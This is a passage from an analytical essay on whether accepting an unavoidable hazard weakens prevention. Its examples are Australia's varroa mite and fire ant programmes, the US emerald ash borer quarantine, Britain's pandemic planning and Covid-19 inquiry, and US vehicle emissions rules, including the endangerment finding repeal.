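The management group approved the new plan on 9 February 2024. The group cut the limit on shared costs from A$132 million to A$100 million, according to the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *National Management Group Communiqué* (2024). This limit covered the whole response since 2022, including the new phase. Allan, writing for New Zealand's beekeeping association, puts the cost of the management plan itself at $16 million. The Australian Honey Bee Industry Council's *AHBIC Industry Update 56* (2024) reports that the parties accepted the bee industry's case for exceptional circumstances and allowed 24 months instead of 12.

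The plan accepted that varroa would probably cross the country, but officials still aimed to slow the spread so that beekeepers and growers had time to prepare. PIRSA notes that more than 70 per cent of the budget went on training and advice. This spending supported prevention as well as adaptation, because a beekeeper who keeps mite numbers down also passes fewer mites to the neighbours.

The remaining containment was weaker and had less joint funding. The parties shared the full cost of developing and delivering the training, part of the cost of regulating hive movements, and none of the cost of enforcement. NSW also set out to remove varroa from its list of prohibited pests, though beekeepers would still have to report it.

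For a while the slower approach seemed to work. Danny Le Feuvre, the head of the bee industry council, told Allan that the mite had spread less far and less quickly than expected, and credited the management plan. This is only modest evidence that the plan worked, because his organisation helped to run it and an expectation is a weak baseline.

Containment of the varroa mite did not last. In September 2025, Victoria lifted its statewide controls on bringing in bees, though it still requires health certificates, according to Agriculture Victoria's *Varroa mite* (2026). The national programme ended in February 2026. By June, varroa was established in New South Wales, Queensland, Victoria, South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory, and only Western Australia and Tasmania remained free of it, according to New England Times' *Varroa mite reality sinks in, calls for managed pollination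 plans* (2026).

Almost half of Australia's registered beekeepers had used the programme's advisers by the time it closed, according to the Australian Honey Bee Industry Council's *AHBIC Industry Update 75* (2026). Several states then paid to keep or add bee officers, and NSW created four compliance posts. Beekeepers and growers now bear much of the cost of living with varroa. In some industries, the fee for hiring hives to pollinate a crop has risen from around $30 to as much as $200, according to the Euroa Gazette's *Bees' biggest killer getting worse*.

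In 2026 laboratories found mites that resist all four synthetic treatments permitted in Australia. Tests up to January 2024 had found no resistance to these chemicals. Agriculture Victoria believes the resistant mites came from a separate incursion in the past few years, and it will not try to eradicate them because varroa is already so widespread. The 2023 decision was about one population of mites, but it also affects the response to later arrivals that are harder to control. Slowing the spread of resistance is still worthwhile because regions the resistant mites have not reached can keep using the chemicals. Officials are tracing hive movements and urging beekeepers to use treatments correctly, but they no longer have a national emergency programme to support this work.

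### Ending the emerald ash borer quarantine

The United States gave up its federal quarantine against the emerald ash borer, an Asian beetle that kills ash trees. Officials first found the beetle in Michigan in 2002. The next year, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, began restricting the movement of ash wood and other goods that could carry the beetle out of infested areas. APHIS's *Removal of Emerald Ash Borer Domestic Quarantine Regulations* (2020) ended these restrictions on 14 January 2021.

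The agency's main reason was that the quarantine had not stopped the beetle. The quarantine began with 13 counties in Michigan and by 2018 covered more than 1,100, over a quarter of the area of the contiguous 48 states. APHIS had never been able to release any area from quarantine. The beetle is hard to detect and has usually been established for at least three to five years before anyone finds it. A mated female can fly up to 12.5 miles in a day. The rules also covered only commercial movement between states, and since 2012 APHIS had allowed unrestricted movement within any connected block of quarantined land.

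These facts are good evidence that the quarantine could not stop the beetle, but they do not show how much the quarantine slowed its spread. A member of the public similarly objected during the consultation that APHIS had no way to determine the programme's full effects. The agency agreed that it could not measure every effect, but thought the growth of the quarantined area was enough to show that the programme had failed to prevent the spread.

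People in western states argued that the beetle was likely to reach them only if someone carried it, because the Rocky Mountains and the lack of ash trees on the Great Plains separated them from the infested area. APHIS replied that widespread plant pests tend to fill the whole range of their hosts over time. That is a claim about whether the beetle will arrive, but the westerners were also worried about when. The agency conceded that ending the rules could bring the beetle to a western state sooner, and that an early arrival would have an economic cost, but it could not say how much more likely an early arrival would be. It delayed the final rule so that states could write their own rules.

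Ending the federal quarantine for the emerald ash borer also ended federal permits, certificates, site visits and investigations of suspected violations (APHIS, 2020). Some states kept their own controls. Connecticut, for example, still limited the movement of firewood (Connecticut DEEP, *Emerald Ash Borer No Longer Regulated by the USDA*, 2021).

APHIS moved the money to other ways of controlling the beetle, chiefly rearing and releasing tiny parasitic wasps, according to its *Questions and Answers*. This is still prevention, because the wasps attack the beetle, so counting only the repealed regulations would overstate the fall in effort. The western states still had a reasonable complaint, because releasing wasps in infested forests does not replace inspecting lorries bound for Oregon.

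### Keeping eradication as the goal

Australia, by contrast, has been trying to eradicate red imported fire ants since officials found them in Brisbane in 2001. The ants sting people and livestock and damage crops. In 2017 governments agreed to spend A$411 million over ten years. An independent review in 2021 found that the programme could not succeed with its existing budget and strategy. In response, governments committed A$593 million for the four years to 2027, aiming to eradicate the ants by 2032.

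Governments have sound reasons to treat the two pests differently. No country had eradicated varroa, but Australia had already eliminated several smaller fire ant outbreaks, including one at Sydney's Port Botany. Baiting also holds back the ants at the edge of the infested area, so the spending can be worthwhile even if eradication fails. Keeping eradication as the goal helps hold together a coalition of governments that might not agree to pay for containment indefinitely.

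The goal of eradication can also make the programme harder to judge. Anderson's distinction between activity and results applies here, since an agency can treat more land every year while the ants continue to spread. If eradication is no longer realistic, governments need to know how much the treatment slows the ants and what that delay is worth, and they can't learn either from a missed eradication date.

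## What happened when Britain planned for a pandemic it thought it could not stop?

British health officials concluded in advance that they could not stop an influenza pandemic and wrote the national plan on that basis, whereas pest officials usually give up on prevention after trying it. The Department of Health published the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in November 2011, after a review of the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic. All four governments of the United Kingdom adopted it, and it was still the only UK-wide pandemic plan when Covid-19 arrived in early 2020. Hallett's first report for the Covid-19 inquiry examines the strategy most fully.

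### The 2011 strategy

In the strategy, officials wrote that attempts to contain or wipe out a new virus would almost certainly fail, both in the country where it emerged and once it reached Britain. They expected local measures to have very limited or partial success in slowing the national spread, and warned that nobody could rely on them to buy time. They were therefore claiming that the hazard would occur, and that it would do so soon.

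British planners assumed that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5 per cent of those would die if no effective treatment was available. In a population of 67 million, that means 33.5 million people ill and up to 837,500 dead. Between 1 and 4 per cent of the sick, or 335,000 to 1.34 million people, would need hospital care. The planners aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them in the worst three weeks.

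Planning for so many deaths is sensible if a virus could cause them, but a measure that lowered the toll by only 1 per cent would save more than 8,000 lives. The prospect of only "partial success" is therefore no reason to reject a measure before comparing its benefits with its costs. Hallett found that the strategy included no way to assess the total impact of any response.

Delaying the spread would also have been valuable, because a vaccine might arrive quickly. In 2009, British doctors began vaccinating people against swine flu about six months after the first British cases.

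The strategy included some measures to limit the spread, such as advice to wash hands, stay at home when ill and keep close contacts to a minimum. But the government planned to encourage healthy people to carry on as normal for as long as possible. It would rely on people to follow advice voluntarily and use legal compulsion only as a last resort. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the inquiry that this was a deliberate and longstanding policy, which the government had reaffirmed in 2017.

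### From the premise to the missing capacity

If a virus will infect much of the population whatever the government does, there is little reason to build a system that can test and trace millions of people. Britain did not have one in January 2020. It routinely traced and isolated the contacts of people with what the National Health Service (NHS) calls high consequence infectious diseases, which are often deadly and hard to detect quickly. But nobody had prepared to do this on the scale of a pandemic.

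This contrast within one health system fits the idea that officials' beliefs about what was possible shaped what they built. They had the means to contain the diseases they thought they could contain, but for the others they had plans for hospitals and mortuaries. The contrast doesn't prove the idea, because an outbreak of a dozen cases is easier to contain than one of a million. Still, a new virus starts with a dozen cases, and Hallett received no adequate explanation of why the two kinds of planning were so separate. Neither kind covered large-scale border screening or quarantine.

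Officials had done more work on legal powers. Before Covid-19, they had drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill, which became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020, according to the UK government's (2026) plan for carrying out its current pandemic strategy. But the draft lacked some of the powers ministers turned out to need. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that there were no guidelines on when to impose a lockdown and no clear expectations of what one would achieve.

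The Treasury had no plan for a lockdown either. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said that as far as he knew, no Western finance ministry had planned for people staying at home for months, because nobody thought it possible until China did it in 2020. The inquiry cites an estimate that the pandemic will cost the British government more than £376 billion. Advance planning could have helped ministers judge which measures were likely to be worth the money, though it would not have avoided the whole cost.

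Exercises mostly followed the same premise. The best known, Exercise Cygnus in October 2016, began in the seventh week of an imaginary influenza pandemic, when the virus had already spread across the country, so officials could practise only adapting to it. But in Exercise Alice, a smaller event earlier that year, officials considered quarantine and contact tracing for an imaginary outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease. The government never revised the 2011 strategy to reflect the lessons of either exercise.

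Officials noted in November 2018 that the strategy needed a "refresh", and a year later they planned one for the following six months. Hallett concluded that this would have been a minor update that did not change the strategy's premise. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer until 2019, said it would have helped to reconsider basic questions, such as whether to let influenza pass through the population.

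The planners' method also made it hard to see how much prevention could reduce the risk. The government's 2019 risk assessment gave a single worst case for an influenza pandemic, with 820,000 deaths. Hallett recommends also estimating the risk in light of the country's capabilities, because a country that can test, trace and isolate people on a large scale faces a smaller risk. With only a single fixed death toll, officials had no figure they could use to argue for building that capacity.

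Hancock told the inquiry that the strategy rested on a "flawed doctrine". In his view, Britain had planned to deal with a disaster when it needed a plan to prevent one, and this was a much bigger mistake than preparing for the wrong virus. He had an obvious interest in blaming the strategy, which he had inherited and been responsible for during the 18 months or so before the pandemic. Hallett holds him partly responsible for the failure to fix its flaws. But she agrees with his criticism. She found that the strategy treated the outcome as inevitable when it should have recommended steps to prevent or limit it, and that this sent the wrong signal to everyone preparing for a pandemic.

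### The decisions of January to March 2020

The inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, covers what the four governments did once the virus appeared. According to the BBC's account, it should have been clear by the end of January 2020 that the virus was a serious and immediate threat. Ministers knew that in the worst case up to 80 per cent of the population would catch it. In *Module 2 Report*, her statement on the findings, Hallett calls February "a lost month". She adds that flawed planning had left Britain with a test and trace system inadequate for a pandemic, and that the governments still did not act once this became clear.

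During these weeks the official policy was containment, which meant finding infected people and isolating them and their contacts, but by 12 March this had failed. Scientific advisers had not recommended a change because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic. The inquiry considers this the wrong approach.

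The criticisms that Britain gave up on prevention too early and kept containment too long are compatible, because containment relied on tracing individual cases, which was only one form of prevention. By March there were far too many cases for the available tests and tracers. The alternative was to reduce contact between people across the whole country. On 12 March the government officially moved from "contain" to "delay" and stopped testing most people who had symptoms but were not in hospital. It did not yet introduce the broad restrictions that could have replaced tracing.

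According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear by 13 March that there were several times more cases than earlier estimated. On 16 March the government advised people to keep their distance from others and asked anyone with symptoms to isolate with their household. On 23 March it ordered people to stay at home. Hallett rejects the criticism that this order was wrong. She argues that by then governments could not accept the number of deaths their advisers expected without it, but that their own earlier inaction had left them with no other choice.

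Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, gives fatalism a larger role. He says experts advised the government to do almost nothing because the country would reach natural herd immunity by September. If he is right, that advice reflected the 2011 premise that Britain could not stop a pandemic. But the inquiry criticised Cummings severely, and he made this claim in a statement attacking its report, so it is weak evidence on its own.

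### How many deaths would an earlier lockdown have prevented?

The inquiry's best-known figure is that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. The percentage comes from modelling by Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. The inquiry calculated the number by subtracting the modelled deaths from the actual deaths.

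The wording caused a dispute over what the model had compared. The Office for Statistics Regulation checked with Ferguson and reported in a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that his scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The figure is therefore an estimate for both sets of measures, not for the legally enforced lockdown alone. The regulator also objected to the inquiry summary's statement that modelling had "established" the result, because all such models depend on assumptions.

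In the inquiry's reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah accepts that "established" was too definitive and points out that the main report is worded more cautiously. He adds that Hallett based her finding on all the evidence she heard, and that this evidence consistently supported locking down a week earlier.

Other critics reject the estimate altogether. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson say the inquiry presented speculative modelling as historical fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. An article in the online magazine UnHerd (2025) calls the figure "simply not credible", citing a meta-analysis (a study combining the results of earlier ones) in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3 per cent on average.

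The two percentages measure different things. An average across many lockdowns includes those that came late, or in places where people were already staying at home. The inquiry's figure concerns the timing of all restrictions while infections were growing exponentially. If infections double every three and a half days, for example, they quadruple during a one-week delay. A week's difference could therefore plausibly have a large effect, though the exact figure is uncertain. The critics' point about the legal order is stronger, because many people were already reducing their contacts after 16 March and the model does not show how much the order added.

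The figure also does not show how many deaths Britain would have avoided over the whole pandemic. The BBC notes that the inquiry did not claim that an earlier lockdown would have reduced the UK's final toll of 227,000. People who escaped infection in spring could still catch the virus in winter. But Britain began vaccinating people in December 2020, so anyone who avoided the virus until they were vaccinated had a better chance of surviving it. The 2011 planners overlooked this kind of benefit when they dismissed the value of delaying infections.

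### Was the premise to blame?

Britain planned on the assumption that it could not stop a pandemic, and when one came, it acted too late. The assumption may have caused the delay, but there are several other possible explanations.

One explanation is that Britain prepared for the wrong virus. Officials believed that a country ready for influenza was "ready for anything", but Woolhouse told the inquiry that this did not work out well. Influenza usually passes from one person to the next in about three days, faster than the original Covid-19 virus did. That leaves less time to find and isolate contacts, so it was reasonable to doubt that influenza could be contained. Planners in 2011 also had evidence that containment fails from swine flu, which Britain had tried to contain from late April 2009 before giving up by early July.

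But those doubts do not justify the whole strategy. It said it could be adapted to other diseases, such as severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). Like COVID-19, SARS is caused by a coronavirus, and by July 2003 health authorities had stopped its spread, mainly by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. SARS was easier to contain than COVID-19 because patients were most infectious once they were clearly ill. Still, its containment showed that governments could sometimes stop a new respiratory virus from causing a pandemic.

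Like Britain, New Zealand had planned mainly for influenza, but its 2017 plan still included prevention. Phases called "keep it out" and "stamp it out", for border controls and the control of clusters, came before a phase called "manage it". In March 2020 the government went further than the plan and set out to eliminate the virus. It closed the border to almost all non-residents on 19 March and began a strict lockdown on 25 March, two days after Britain's.

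New Zealand had about 200 confirmed cases and no deaths when its lockdown began, while Britain had more than 6,000 cases and over 300 deaths when it locked down. By early June New Zealand had no known active cases, and fewer than 25 people had died. It kept elimination as its goal until October 2021, by which time it had vaccines.

Belief does not explain all of this difference. New Zealand is remote, has far fewer visitors than Britain and confirmed its first case only on 28 February, so its ministers could see what was happening in Italy before they decided. The same lockdown would not have eliminated the virus as quickly in Britain, where it was already widespread. New Zealand's change of course is also a reason not to put too much weight on written plans. Its government had expected to manage a pandemic but changed its mind within weeks, and Britain's in effect abandoned the 2011 strategy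 a little later.

A plan has a more lasting effect on what a government has available when it changes its mind. This is clearest in the East Asian states that had recently dealt with a dangerous coronavirus. After SARS, Taiwan set up a central command for epidemics, and it began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. It recorded seven Covid-19 deaths in 2020. After a MERS outbreak killed 38 people in 2015, South Korea changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. By the end of 2020 it had recorded about 900 Covid-19 deaths, compared with more than 70,000 in Britain, and had never ordered the whole country to stay at home.

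These countries are the best evidence that planning to stop a virus builds the means to do so, but the cause is hard to isolate even there. SARS and MERS gave officials evidence that containment could work and gave the public a reason to accept masks, tracing and quarantine. Britain had no such outbreak, though it could have learned from theirs. According to Hallett, the government never updated the 2011 strategy with lessons from SARS, MERS or Ebola. Hancock said he had "no idea" why the government had ignored the approach of countries that had experienced SARS.

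Poor data also delayed the response. Chinese figures understated the number of severe cases at first, which had nothing to do with Britain's 2011 strategy. British scientists underestimated how fast the virus was spreading at home, partly because the strategy had left the country with little testing capacity and so it detected fewer cases.

Complacency is the explanation that fits least well with fatalism. The BBC reports that the inquiry found Boris Johnson, the prime minister, too optimistic in early 2020 that the virus would amount to nothing. The health department also gave misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. A minister who expects a hazard to be mild, or trusts the system to handle it, will delay action just as a fatalist would. But the assurances are connected with the 2011 premise. Hallett points out that Britain was prepared only to carry out the 2011 strategy,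 which meant managing deaths rather than preventing them.

If the belief that a pandemic could not be stopped had been the main cause of the delay in spring 2020, the governments should have acted faster that autumn. By then they had dropped the old strategy, seen that restrictions could reverse the spread, and gained far better data and more testing. Yet England did not impose a short lockdown in late September or early October, when it might have worked, and began its second national lockdown on 5 November. Hallett calls the repeated failures inexcusable. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn, although it had started with the same 2011 strategy as England.

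The delay in autumn suggests that ministers were also reluctant to impose restrictions before the harm was visible, whatever they believed about the virus. The 2011 premise that a pandemic could not be stopped therefore explains what Britain lacked in January 2020 better than it explains how slowly ministers acted. Britain had never had mass testing and tracing, so their absence was not strictly a fall in effort, but the premise gave officials a reason not to build them.

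### What Britain plans for now

In March 2026 the UK government replaced the 2011 plan with a new one, introduced in its *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (2026). The new plan covers all types of pandemic, including those spread by touch, food and water, blood, sex or insects.

The UK government's new strategy still treats a pandemic as inevitable. *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026) calls a future pandemic "a certainty" and gives a worst case much like the old one, with half the population ill, 1.34 million people in hospital and 840,000 deaths. But it now says explicitly that these figures are for an unmitigated pandemic, and the government's stated aim in the early stage is to contain the first cases.

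Many of the planned measures would fill gaps that Covid-19 exposed. The UK Health Security Agency, which Britain set up during the pandemic, is to build a digital service for ordering tests and tracing contacts that can expand to meet demand in any pandemic. It will also stock testing chemicals and equipment so that mass testing can start several weeks sooner. The health department is to finish a draft law covering all kinds of pandemic by March 2027. Officials will also prepare a catalogue of possible restrictions, with estimates of their health benefits and social and economic costs. The UK government says that faster testing and tracing should reduce its reliance on large-scale lockdowns. Hallett similarly argues that early action is the way to avoid them.

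The strategy comes with about £1 billion for health protection in the current spending period, but that sum also covers adaptation, such as protective equipment and medicines, so it is a poor measure of spending on prevention. Later funding depends on future spending reviews, and most of the promised capacity is not due until 2030. Hallett had criticised the government's earlier resilience plans for vague commitments and a lack of deadlines. The new strategy has more dates, but it is a programme for building capacity and does not set out when a government would try to suppress a virus.

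Exercise Pegasus, which helped shape the strategy, tested how Britain would respond to a new disease without immediate access to vaccines or treatments. Early findings showed that officials, particularly in local services, needed a clearer idea of who would make which decisions. The government said it would publish the full results in winter 2026.

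## Has accepting future warming weakened government action on emissions?

A government can accept that some warming is unavoidable and still try to prevent more, so it is hard to tell when one has given up on prevention. A minister who promises to prepare for a warmer world may be referring only to the warming expected over the next few decades, which past emissions have largely determined, or may have lost interest in cutting emissions.

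### The taboo on adaptation

Many environmentalists in the 1990s feared that talk of adaptation would weaken support for cutting emissions, because voters who thought they could cope with a warmer climate would see less reason to pay for cleaner energy. In 1992, the year before he became US vice-president, Al Gore wrote that relying on adaptation was a "kind of laziness".

*Climate change 2007: Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (Pielke, Prins and colleagues, 2007) argued that governments could no longer treat adaptation as taboo, because emission cuts would take decades to noticeably affect the climate. Meanwhile, people were becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to emissions, such as rapid population growth along coasts, and developing countries were demanding help.

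In the Philippines, for example, policymakers had begun to worry about seas rising 1 to 3 millimetres a year but overlooked groundwater pumping, which was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more. Pielke and colleagues also cite an estimate that the number of people at risk of malaria would double by 2080 without climate change, and that climate change would add at most 7 per cent. Cutting emissions would do little about either problem.

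These examples show that countries need adaptation whatever happens to emissions, but Pielke and colleagues did not test whether adaptation weakens support for emission cuts. They complained of the reverse, that 15 years of attention to emissions had left adaptation neglected.

Gore told *The Economist* in 2008 that he "used to think adaptation subtracted from our efforts on prevention", but he changed his mind because poor countries were vulnerable and needed help (Pielke 2008, *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*). Their need is a good reason to accept some risk that adaptation will crowd out prevention, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

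*Adaptation to Global Warming* (2010) gives a different reason to pursue both policies. Climate models cannot yet predict what a particular region will have to adapt to, so nobody can say whether adapting will cost more or less than controlling emissions. A government that relies on adaptation alone therefore cannot know how much it will have to spend.

Adaptation then became a normal part of climate policy. At Cancún in 2010, governments agreed to give it the same priority as cutting emissions, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 set goals for both. Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 already covered both, setting limits on emissions and requiring a national adaptation programme. By the IPCC's 2022 assessment, at least 170 countries included adaptation in their climate policies, and 56 had laws aimed mainly at cutting emissions.

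Emission laws kept spreading after the taboo on adaptation ended. This is evidence against a large, widespread drop in efforts to cut emissions because of adaptation. But clean energy also became much cheaper in those years, and governments might have done even more without the turn to adaptation.

### The 2018 fuel-economy statement

The clearest case of a government agency using a warming forecast while proposing to weaken prevention came in 2018 from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency that sets fuel-economy standards for cars. Under plans from 2012, the average requirement for new cars and light trucks would have risen to 46.8 miles per gallon by the 2025 model year. NHTSA proposed to freeze it at about 37.

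US law requires federal agencies to estimate the environmental effects of their major decisions. NHTSA's *Draft Environmental Impact Statement for the Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule* (2018) projected that the world would warm by 3.48°C by 2100 if the agency kept the planned standards. Freezing the standards instead would add 7.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100 and increase warming by 0.003°C (0.005°F). The agency called the effects on the climate "extremely small".

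The 3.48°C is relative to the average for 1986 to 2005. Including earlier warming brings the rise to about 4°C above preindustrial levels, according to The Press Democrat's *Trump administration predicts 7-degree rise in global temperatures*. The newspaper reported that the analysis treated this warming as inevitable. It quoted the agency as saying that avoiding such warming would require moving the economy and vehicles away from fossil fuels, which was "not currently technologically feasible or economically feasible".

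The agency's figure of 3.48°C came from a scenario in which governments adopted no further climate policies. The warming was therefore co-fated with inaction, in Chrysippus's sense. Because it depended on governments not acting, the figure could not show that action was pointless. In 2025, the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to warming of about 2.8°C above preindustrial levels.

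The effect would have looked small without the gloomy scenario too. NHTSA ran a second analysis that assumed some foreseeable climate policies around the world, and the freeze still added 0.003°C. If anything, a hotter future strengthens the case for the standards. If climate damage rises with the square of the warming, an extra 0.003°C does about twice as much harm in a world that has warmed by 4°C as in one that has warmed by 2°C.

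### Is a small share a reason to do nothing?

In the California Attorney General's *Detailed NEPA Comments* (2018), a coalition of states and cities objected to the comparison, arguing that if 7.4 billion tonnes is negligible, then "no action on any front is warranted". The warming in the agency's projection equals 1,160 steps of 0.003°C. If governments dismissed every step as too small to prevent, all of the warming would occur, even though the total was worth preventing.

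How small the freeze looks depends on the total it is set against.

| Total, in carbon dioxide | The freeze's 7.4 billion tonnes as a share |
|---|---|
| Global emissions from 2021 to 2100, with some new climate policies | 0.18% |
| Emissions from US cars and light trucks over the same period | 10% |
| What the world could still emit, as of 2018, for a two-thirds chance of staying below 1.5°C | 1.8% |
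| One year of global emissions | 18% |

Whether the standards were worth having depends on how their cost compares with the harm they would prevent, which none of these percentages measures. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $50 of damage worldwide, the freeze would cause $370 billion of damage, before any discount for harm in the distant future. If a tenth of that damage fell on the United States, an agency that counted only American losses would put the damage at $37 billion. The states and cities accused NHTSA of counting climate damage this way.

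The agency's comparison has some merit. Its arithmetic was sound, since by the IPCC's best estimate each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C, so 7.4 billion tonnes adds roughly 0.003°C. Officials and voters should know that one country's car standards cannot noticeably cool the planet. NHTSA also put a dollar value on the extra damage in a separate economic analysis, so it did not treat the harm as zero.

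The California Attorney General and the other critics conceded that NHTSA had made the same kind of global comparison in 2012, when it was tightening the standards. They replied that the agency had then been putting a useful cut in perspective, but was now playing down an increase. Since NHTSA made the same kind of comparison for opposite decisions, the tiny temperature figure probably did not drive either of them. The agency's stated case for the freeze relied heavily on the price of new cars and on road safety. In March 2017, more than a year before the draft appeared, President Trump had also promised to revisit the standards.

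NHTSA later gave up the full freeze. In its *Final Environmental Impact Statement for the Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule* (2020), it chose increases of 1.5 per cent a year, which would bring the average requirement to 40.4 miles per gallon by 2026. The agency estimated that American drivers would still use 200 billion gallons more fuel by 2050 than under the 2012 plans, compared with 226 billion more under a freeze.

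### Incremental steps in the Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court had already considered a similar argument in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). Massachusetts, which was losing coastline to the rising sea, and other states sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The EPA argued that the states had no right to sue, partly because American car standards would make no meaningful difference while emissions were growing in countries such as China and India.

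The court disagreed by five votes to four. The majority wrote that agencies "do not generally resolve massive problems in one fell regulatory swoop" but reduce them over time. American transport then produced about 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, so the majority considered regulating cars a substantial step. A cut in American emissions would slow the growth of the global total whatever other countries did.

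Chief Justice John Roberts disagreed, pointing out that new American vehicles produced only a fraction of that 6 per cent. He thought the link between regulating them and saving Massachusetts's coast was too speculative. Both his objection and the majority's remarks about incremental steps concerned the requirements for a court to hear a case. The ruling therefore established that a measure can have some benefit without solving the whole problem, but not that every small cut in emissions is worth its cost.

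The court also held that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and that EPA had to decide whether they endangered the public. In 2009 the agency concluded that they did, and this "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles.

### Futility and the endangerment finding

EPA proposed to withdraw the finding in 2025 and did so in February 2026, when it also repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles. Its main reason, given in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), was that the Clean Air Act does not let it set vehicle standards in response to global climate change.

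According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), EPA's third justification for repeal was that the standards were futile and could be repealed on that ground even if the agency had the legal power to set them. EPA (2026) said that the standards "do not impact in any material way" the harms it had identified in 2009. The American Public Power Association reports that the agency found that even eliminating all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would have no material effect on climate change.

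EPA's version of the argument is stronger than NHTSA's because EPA considered all American vehicles rather than one change to vehicle standards. But the total is small only compared with the world's emissions. NHTSA had projected that American cars and light trucks would emit 77.8 billion tonnes from 2021 to 2100, which implies about 0.035°C of warming. In 2016 they produced about 3 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide. If 3 per cent is too little to matter, all but a handful of countries could ignore their entire emissions, although these smaller emitters together produce more than a third of the world's total.

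Critics also found EPA's position inconsistent. The agency's 2025 proposal cited an Energy Department report that called the dangers of climate change overstated, but the final rule dropped those citations, according to *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal* (Pillion, 2026). EPA now said its decision did not depend on climate science. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Trump EPA's Endangerment Finding Repeal* objects that nobody can judge the effect of vehicle emissions to be negligible without relying on climate science. In Earthjustice's *Petition for Reconsideration*, environmental groups add that the futility argument rests on new technical analyses, which they call fatally flawed.

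The main legal argument has critics too, including some who sympathise with it. *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, is by a contributor who once drafted a brief making the same argument about the Clean Air Act but thinks the Supreme Court settled the question against EPA in 2007. If judges agree, the futility argument will matter more, because it is meant to support the repeal even if EPA has the power to regulate.

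The court case over the repeal is moving slowly. Health and environmental groups sued in the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 February 2026, and a coalition including 24 states followed in March, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. The repeal was due to take effect on 20 April. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), written by a supporter of the repeal, reports that on 22 April the court postponed the main written arguments until it had dealt with preliminary motions. On 5 October the judges refused to suspend the repeal while young challengers pursue their case, according to *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026). The law firm Davis Polk expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court.

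Prevention has fallen, whatever the courts decide later. Manufacturers no longer have to control, measure or report greenhouse gases from their vehicles, including those from earlier model years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act*. But the same administration was also cutting back on adaptation, so adaptation was not crowding out prevention. In April 2025 it moved to end the main federal programme of grants for protecting communities before disasters, though a court later ruled against it.

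### Do places that adapt more cut emissions less?

In *Climate change response in Europe*, Diana Reckien and colleagues (2014) examined the official climate plans of 200 large and medium-sized cities in 11 European countries. Of these cities, 65 per cent had a plan to cut emissions and 28 per cent had a plan to adapt. Every city with an adaptation plan also had an emissions plan, whereas cities that plan to adapt might be expected to neglect their emissions if adaptation crowds out prevention. If the two kinds of plan had been unrelated, about 20 of the 56 cities with adaptation plans would have had no emissions plan.

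That is a strong positive association, but it is weak evidence about cause. Many cities wrote their emissions plans first and added adaptation later, so the absence of cities with only an adaptation plan may reflect the order in which the two kinds of plan became popular. A plan is also a weak measure of effort, because a city can keep one while cutting the staff meant to carry it out.

Other factors encourage cities to adopt both emissions and adaptation plans. *The influence of drivers and barriers on urban adaptation and mitigation plans* (Reckien and colleagues, 2015) linked both kinds of plan to a city's population, income per head and membership of climate networks. *How are cities planning to respond to climate change?* (Reckien and colleagues, 2018) covered 885 cities in the European Union and found that those in countries that required local climate plans were nearly twice as likely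 to have an emissions plan and about five times as likely to have an adaptation plan.

Factors such as voters' concern about the climate can completely hide crowding out, in which adaptation reduces spending on cutting emissions. For example, voters might care about the climate in 50 cities but not in another 50. Each concerned city would spend £10 million on cutting emissions if it did not adapt, but it builds flood defences and therefore spends only £8 million. Each of the other cities spends £2 million on cutting emissions and nothing on adaptation. A researcher would find that cities that adapt spend four times as much on cutting emissions, even though adaptation reduced their spending by a fifth.

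The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A council that has already decided that emission cuts are hopeless may build sea walls for that reason. Adaptation and low effort on emissions would then occur together, but fatalism would have caused both.

Data on climate spending suggest a rough upper limit on how much money adaptation could have diverted from cutting emissions. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, counted almost $1.3 trillion a year of climate finance worldwide in 2021 and 2022, of which about $63 billion, or 5 per cent, went to adaptation. Even if all of that money had come out of budgets for cutting emissions, those budgets would have shrunk by only about 5 per cent. However, the count omits much private and local spending on adaptation. It also does not measure any loss of political support for cutting emissions, which might stop a government from passing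 a carbon tax that would have cost the treasury nothing.

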